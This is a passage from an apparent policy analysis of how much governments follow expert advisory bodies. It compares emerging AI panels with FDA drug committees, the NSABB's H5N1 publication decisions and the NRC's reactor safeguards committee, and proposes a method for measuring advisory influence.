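The French presidency traces the meeting to talks between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit on 17 June, two weeks before the UN panel published anything, so France started this process without the panel's work. Bengio took part in the meeting, and the Paris Call covers loss of control and independent evaluation, both of which the panel had written about, so the panel's work could still have influenced the text.

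Advice and decisions often come close together because both respond to the same event, and the UN case is unusual only in how much happened in one week. An advisory body that counts every later decision as its own success will therefore badly overestimate its influence. It has better evidence if a decision-maker cites its work, copies its wording or abandons an earlier position after reading it. For evidence of this kind, the American commission can point to clauses in an act of Congress, while the UN panel so far has the Secretary-General's support and what some diplomats say about their agenda.

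| Route | Who receives the advice | Duty to reply | Publicity | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021 | Congress and the president | None for Congress; the president must respond to public reports of committees that advise him | Public reports; open meetings after a court ruling in 2020 | Several proposals in the defence act for 2021 |
| US homeland security AI board, 2024 to 2025 | Secretary of homeland security; infrastructure operators | None | Published guidance | Voluntary guidance; a new administration ended the board |
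| CAISI's tests of models | Federal officials | None | The government chooses what to publish | Testing agreements with five developers; unclear link to the June 2026 order |
| Outside auditors under the White House accord | The companies; the government only if they share the findings | None in law | No legal duty to publish | None known |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers | None | Some published tests; private briefings | Letter to business leaders after the Mythos tests |
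| UK Joint Committee on Human Rights | Government and Parliament | Reply within two months, by convention | Public report | No commitment to a bill known |
| UN panel's July report | All member states, through the Global Dialogue | None | Public | A non-binding summary by the Dialogue's co-chairs; some effect on the agenda |
| UN panel's September brief | All member states | None | Public | The Secretary-General's statement of support |

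## How often governments follow expert advice

Nobody can yet calculate how often governments follow the advice of AI panels. By December 2026 the UN panel had published only two assessments, and the EU panel's one documented effect was to add questions to a legal demand. Three American bodies that review medicines, dangerous biological research and nuclear reactor safety have longer records, but each only partly resembles an AI panel.

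### How a drug committee works

The FDA decides whether a medicine needs a committee meeting and writes the question the committee will vote on. Before the meeting, it publishes its own analysis of the evidence. At the meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers present their cases, and patients and other members of the public speak. The committee then discusses the evidence and votes, but the FDA doesn't have to follow the result.

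In July 2026, for example, a committee considered a cell therapy for heart disease in patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting condition. Two days earlier, the FDA had argued in a published document that the therapy had missed the main goals of its trial. After painful testimony from families, the members voted 9 to 3 that the company had not provided "substantial evidence of effectiveness", according to BioSpace's *FDA reviewers vote against approval of Capricor's DMD therapy*. Cynthia Tifft, who voted no, was frustrated by the question's wording and said she was answering "the question that was asked". She and others might have voted differently if the FDA had asked whether patients with no alternative should be able to try the therapy.

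The voting procedure also affects the result. Until 2007, members of FDA advisory committees often voted one after another, and about 45% of questions ended in a unanimous vote. The FDA then told committees to vote simultaneously, and the share fell to 26%, probably in part because members could no longer copy earlier votes.

### How often the FDA agreed

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which a committee voted on a medical product. It compared each recommendation with the FDA's final action, then used a statistical model to identify which features of a meeting were associated with disagreement between the committee and the agency.

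The FDA departed from its advisory committees' advice 22% of the time. It was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases, for example by rejecting a product the members had supported, and more lenient in the rest.

The FDA was more likely to depart from an advisory committee's advice when the committee's vote was divided. Ross told MedCity News, in *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), that a divided vote was the only characteristic that predicted a departure, although the published results also show more departures on safety questions than on approvals. Media coverage, statements by public speakers and members' conflicts of interest made no measurable difference. This is consistent with evidence that members' financial ties are associated with how they vote, because Zhang and colleagues studied what the agency did after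 the vote.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examines advisory committee meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. Of the 409 meetings, 298 produced a vote that the researchers could compare with an FDA action. The agency's action matched the vote in 262 of those cases, or 88%.

But they found that the FDA usually departed in the other direction, by approving drugs that a committee had rejected. The two studies covered different products and years, but much of the contradiction comes from how long the researchers waited before counting. Zhang and colleagues looked only at the first year after each vote. Daval and colleagues counted new-drug decisions both ways:

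| When counted | Approved after a positive vote | Not approved after a negative vote | FDA stricter than committee | FDA more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 | 58 of 66 | 22 drugs | 8 drugs |
| 30 November 2022 | 142 of 147 | 40 of 60 | 5 drugs | 20 drugs |

After one year, the FDA had been stricter than its advisers in 22 of 30 disagreements, or 73%, almost exactly the share Zhang and colleagues found. By the end of 2022, it had been more lenient in 20 of 25. The 2022 count leaves out eight votes that a later vote replaced. Most of the apparent refusals in the first year were delays, and some of the rejected drugs reached the market years later.

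The FDA can approve a drug after a negative vote without overruling its advisers, because the company may have produced better evidence in the meantime. Among the drugs it eventually approved, half of those with a negative vote waited more than 700 days, compared with 74 days for those with a positive vote. One committee advised the FDA to wait for further trial results before approving the cancer drug pembrolizumab for a type of breast cancer, and the FDA waited. It approved two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, before the results that their committees had wanted to see were available. A simple count of approvals and refusals would record all three as approvals, whether or not the FDA had waited for the results.

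Governments will probably agree with an AI panel less than 88% of the time. A drug committee answers a question about one product using trial data, and the FDA has to decide on the application anyway. But governments can receive a report from the UN panel without deciding anything. The closest equivalent to a drug committee's advice is the EU panel's qualified alert, which concerns a named model and requires the AI Office to make a decision.

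### Why agreement doesn't prove influence

The FDA's decisions would sometimes match its committees' votes even if it ignored them. By November 2022, 71% of the new-drug votes that Daval and colleagues compared had been positive, and the FDA had approved 78% of the drugs. If the votes and decisions were unrelated, they would match about 62% of the time (0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.22). They actually matched 88% of the time, so they are connected, but only the agreement above 62% is evidence of that.

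Daval and colleagues mention three possible causes of that connection. The advisers may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was already going to do, or the FDA may organise the meeting to favour the decision it wants. The first two are hard to tell apart because advisers and officials read the same trial results, so both will support a drug that plainly works.

The FDA can influence the vote by writing the question and presenting its own analysis, but committees don't always agree with it. The day after the vote on the cell therapy, the same committee considered RP1, a melanoma treatment. BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust* reports that the members voted 10 to 3 for approval, even though the FDA's reviewers had described the treatment's main trial as "not interpretable".

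The FDA's main power over its advisers is that it usually doesn't have to consult them. The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. Committees had reviewed over half of the new drugs the FDA approved in 2010, but only 6% of those it approved in 2021. Advisers may therefore have much less influence over drugs in general than the 88% agreement rate for a few selected drugs suggests. RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* reports that researchers asked whether the agency has any stable, transparent criteria for choosing which drugs to refer.

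The FDA also rarely went back to a committee that had voted no. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, interprets this as a way to avoid scrutiny before a controversial reversal. That may be true, but the counts don't show why the agency did it. Officials may have skipped a second meeting because meetings are expensive and slow, or because they thought the new evidence was clear enough.

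In September 2025 the FDA's head of drug evaluation, George Tidmarsh, said the agency wanted to stop holding votes on individual drugs because he didn't think they were "needed", according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. The cancer drug committee's meeting on 30 April 2026 was the first by any FDA drug committee in nine months, McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*.

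The FDA went against three of its seven advisory committee votes in 2025, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies quoted in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes is a small sample. Even if the chance of a departure had stayed at 16% for each vote, three or more departures would occur in about one year out of eleven. The fall in the number of meetings is much better evidence that the committees have lost influence.

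For an AI panel, a right to be consulted may matter more than a high acceptance rate for its advice. A law could list the decisions on which an agency must consult the panel first. If the agency instead chooses which decisions to refer, it should at least publish its criteria and the cases it didn't refer.

### The bird flu papers

In the autumn of 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) had to judge research that was dangerous to publish but might also be dangerous to withhold. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. The natural virus rarely passes from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Fouchier's team had submitted its paper to *Science*,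 and Kawaoka's team had submitted its paper to *Nature*.

The board thought the world should know that H5N1 could evolve in this way. But it feared that someone could use the details to make the virus, and in December it advised the teams and journals to leave them out. Selected scientists were still meant to get the full information. The US health department passed on this advice, which neither journal had to follow.

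At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their results. They then revised both papers. The health department called the board back on 29 and 30 March to read the new versions, question the authors and hear a classified security briefing.

This time the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. On Fouchier's, it voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions after some corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons:

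| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | No; the altered viruses don't appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes; the viruses spread between ferrets and appear as dangerous as the original strain |
| Would publication help public health? | It may help officials to monitor the virus and prepare vaccines | Perhaps, but not soon; it may even distract them from the mutations that occur in nature |
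| What about other countries? | Withholding the details could damage cooperation on flu | Cooperation is essential, but its benefits are unlikely to come quickly |

In the case in the first row, eighteen experts read the same manuscript and questioned its author, but still disagreed about what his virus could do. Further experiments might have settled that factual dispute, although they would have carried risks too. The board's members also disagreed about how to weigh a small chance of a pandemic against better surveillance, and a single vote on publication reflected both disagreements.

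After the meeting, Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to get the result they wanted. The NIH rejected this. Outsiders couldn't judge his claim because the session was closed and some of the evidence was classified.

### What the split vote did to the board's authority

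The board kept its authority in the short run. The health secretary accepted its recommendations by 20 April, three weeks after the vote, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The government followed the board's advice even though its members were divided. The FDA follows divided committees less often than united ones.

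The 12 to 6 vote still left officials more discretion than a unanimous one would have. If three members of the majority had switched, the vote would have been tied. The secretary could have cited six of her own experts to refuse publication, or twelve to allow it. The advice was easiest to accept if she already wanted publication, and Osterholm essentially complained that her department did.

The reversal may have damaged the board's credibility more than the split did. The board had told two journals to withhold information, then within four months advised them to publish most of it. It could fairly reply that the papers and the evidence had changed. But critics could cite the second vote as evidence either that the original warning had been exaggerated or that the board had given in to pressure.

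The board's later history does not clearly show how much the government respected its advice. In 2014 the NIH replaced 11 long-serving members and described this as ordinary rotation. A few months later, the government paused funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous and asked the board for advice on them. The policy it adopted in 2017 drew on the board's recommendations, which suggests that the government had not lost all respect for its advisers.

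CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the government announced rules for reviewing federally funded research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins on 29 March, the day the meeting began. The March votes came too late to have caused this policy, but the board had argued earlier that reviewers should look for such risks near the start of a project, before anyone has written a paper. NSABB states that the new policy rested on this principle and on the urgency of the board's recent deliberations. The board's general advice therefore probably influenced policy more than its verdict on two papers did.

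Its first recommendation also had a practical flaw, because nobody had a working system for sharing sensitive details only with the scientists who needed them. In March the board was still urging the government to develop one. A panel that proposes restricting access to an AI model should first check that somebody can carry out the restrictions.

The case closely resembles AI in some respects. Publishing a paper is as hard to undo as releasing a model that anyone can download, and experts on both subjects have to judge misuse that hasn't happened yet. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because the US government had funded both flu projects and could attach conditions to future money, whereas private companies pay for most frontier AI.

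### A review that the law requires

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews nuclear reactors for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The physicist Edward Teller chaired one of its predecessors, the Reactor Safeguards Committee, and later called it "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop". *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) describes how the present committee got its legal powers.

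In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build an experimental reactor in Michigan. The advisory committee reported privately that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor could operate there safely. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued a conditional construction permit anyway by three votes to one. The companies still had to resolve the safety concerns before they could get an operating licence. But the commission refused to give the committee's report to Michigan's governor and would show it to Congress only in confidence.

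Congress responded in 1957 with a law that required the committee to review every application for a commercial reactor and made its reports public. The commission had objected that experts would be less candid in public. Congressional staff answered that serious scientists would not change their findings just because people could read them.

Today, the NRC's staff write a draft safety evaluation, which the committee examines, usually in open session, before publishing its own report. If the committee recommends changes, the staff publish a reply saying what they will do or why they disagree. The commissioners settle any remaining dispute. They must hear from the committee before granting a licence, but they can grant one over its objections.

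In its report for the 2023 financial year, the committee counted about 85% of its recommendations as fully implemented or due to be, and the rest as partly implemented or due to be. The 85% figure is the committee's own assessment and includes changes that were promised but not yet made. It also gives a correction to one sentence the same weight as a change to a reactor's cooling system.

Individual cases are more convincing. In 1959 the committee wouldn't accept a new type of reactor in Piqua, Ohio, without a stronger containment system, and the applicant agreed to add one. Much later, it reviewed six applications for reactor site permits and recommended a change to only one, for Grand Gulf in Mississippi. It wanted the staff to be more explicit about the danger of explosions from transport accidents on the river, and the staff then asked the applicant for more analysis and included it in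 their final evaluation.

Critics argue that the compulsory review is out of date. Rep. Harshbarger's office, in *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, points out that the regulator had little expertise of its own in 1957 and has a great deal now. A draft bill from the same office (2026) inserts "if applicable" after references to the committee's report, which would allow for applications that the committee hasn't reviewed. Bowen and colleagues agree that a second review of an approved design may be wasteful, but they want the committee to decide which reviews to skip, because the commissioners would rely on staff who might not want their work examined. Meserve, one of the three authors, used to chair the NRC, so he knows the process well but may be attached to it.

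The law protects the reactor committee more than it protects the FDA's committees. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the committee's functions to the minimum the law requires. That order could narrow the committee's work, but only Congress can remove the required reviews. The FDA's leaders could hold fewer meetings without a change in the law.

No AI panel has a comparable role, because neither the EU nor the US government licenses general-purpose models before their release. Copying the arrangement would also be difficult. For eight combined construction and operating licences, the committee took an average of 2.5 months to report after the staff's draft, only about 3% of a seven-year process. The same delay would be very long for a developer that releases a new model every few months. An AI panel with this duty would need to review only models with new abilities, or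 start its review while the developer was still testing.

### A method for judging influence

Anyone who wants to know whether an advisory body has changed a decision needs to start before the decision. These five steps would work for an AI panel:

1. Record what the agency intends to do before it hears the advice. The FDA's briefing documents do part of this. The AI Office could write a dated memo before each panel meeting and publish it after the case closes.
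2. List every recommendation separately, including the minor ones, and mark which would require the agency to change its plan.
3. Trace each recommendation into the decision. Look for the panel's wording, a new condition or a dropped proposal, and check the dates.
4. Note the reasons that the agency gives, especially when it refuses.
5. Estimate what would have happened without the advice, using similar cases that the panel didn't review and interviews with people who opposed it.

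The first step can change the result a great deal. Suppose a panel makes 20 recommendations and the agency adopts 17, a rate of 85%. If 14 of the 20 were already in the agency's memo, the panel asked for only six changes and got three, a rate of 50%.

The last step is the hardest because nobody can observe what didn't happen. Close votes can help. A drug that wins by 7 to 6 is probably about as good as one that loses by 6 to 7. If the FDA approved far more of the narrow winners, the vote itself would be the likely reason. Researchers would need many close votes to be sure, and AI panels may not produce enough of them for decades. Until then, they will have to compare individual cases:

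| Case | Agency's position beforehand | Advice | What happened | Likely result without the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Gulf site permit | The staff had drafted their safety evaluation | Be more explicit about explosions on the river | The staff obtained more analysis and added it | Probably a permit without that analysis |
| Fouchier's bird flu paper | The health department had passed on advice to remove details | Publish after corrections, by 12 votes to 6 | The secretary agreed within three weeks | Unclear; officials may already have wanted to publish |
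| RP1 for melanoma | FDA reviewers called the trial "not interpretable" | Approve, by 10 votes to 3 | The August 2026 deadline passed without an announced decision | Unclear; new FDA leaders had already reversed other refusals |

Grand Gulf is the least dramatic case here but the best evidence of influence. The staff had a written draft, the committee asked for a specific change, and the staff made it. Even an approval of RP1 would be hard to interpret. It would go against the reviewers' published view, which would suggest that the vote mattered, but the FDA's acting leaders were also trying to repair relations with companies and patients.

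This method will miss influence that occurs before the agency writes anything down. A company that expects tough questions from the reactor committee may fix its design before it applies, and an official who knows the panel will object may never propose the plan. Advice can also take years to affect a decision, so an evaluator who stops after 12 months can wrongly record a failure. In 1966, for example, the reactor committee wrote that regulators had paid too little attention to planning for emergencies, and its criticism eventually led to minimum requirements for emergency plans.

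### Credible, relevant and legitimate advice

David Cash and colleagues argued in an influential paper, *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), that scientific information is more likely to influence public decisions if the people involved see it as credible, salient and legitimate. They drew on studies of environmental policy. Credible means that the evidence and arguments are scientifically sound, salient means relevant to the decision, and legitimate means that the experts produced the information fairly and considered different interests and values. Cash and colleagues also warned that improving one of these qualities often harms another.

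The bird flu case fits this quite well. The first recommendation came from respected scientists and answered an urgent question, but it risked making the United States appear to withhold useful health information from countries where the virus was spreading. The majority gave that risk as one reason for changing the recommendation. The case also shows the trade-off, since the classified briefing made the second recommendation more relevant to security officials but harder for anyone else to trust.

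But governments can reject advice that has all three qualities. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission issued the permit against the advice of its own experts, who had answered exactly the question it faced. There is no sign that the commissioners thought the process unfair. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a committee had voted almost unanimously against it. The committee's members were qualified, the question concerned that drug, and the meeting was open to the public.

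Committee members' conflicts of interest didn't predict whether the FDA departed from their advice. This also fits the theory poorly, because conflicts should make advice look less credible and less fair. One explanation is that the FDA's own scientists can check the evidence, so the agency doesn't need to rely on its advisers' reputation. Most ministers lack such staff on frontier AI, so they will probably care more about who is advising them.

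Any such test risks circular reasoning, because researchers may infer that a minister found a report credible from the fact that she followed it, or irrelevant from the fact that she ignored it. In a fair test, officials would rate the advice on each quality before deciding, and researchers would then check whether the ratings predict what the officials do. The UN and EU panels could arrange this now, while they have few reports to cover.

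The test should also record whether the agency had to respond to the advice. In 1956, the reactor committee's members were already credible and their advice was relevant. The 1957 law added publication and a required review, so the commission could no longer keep its experts' doubts secret.
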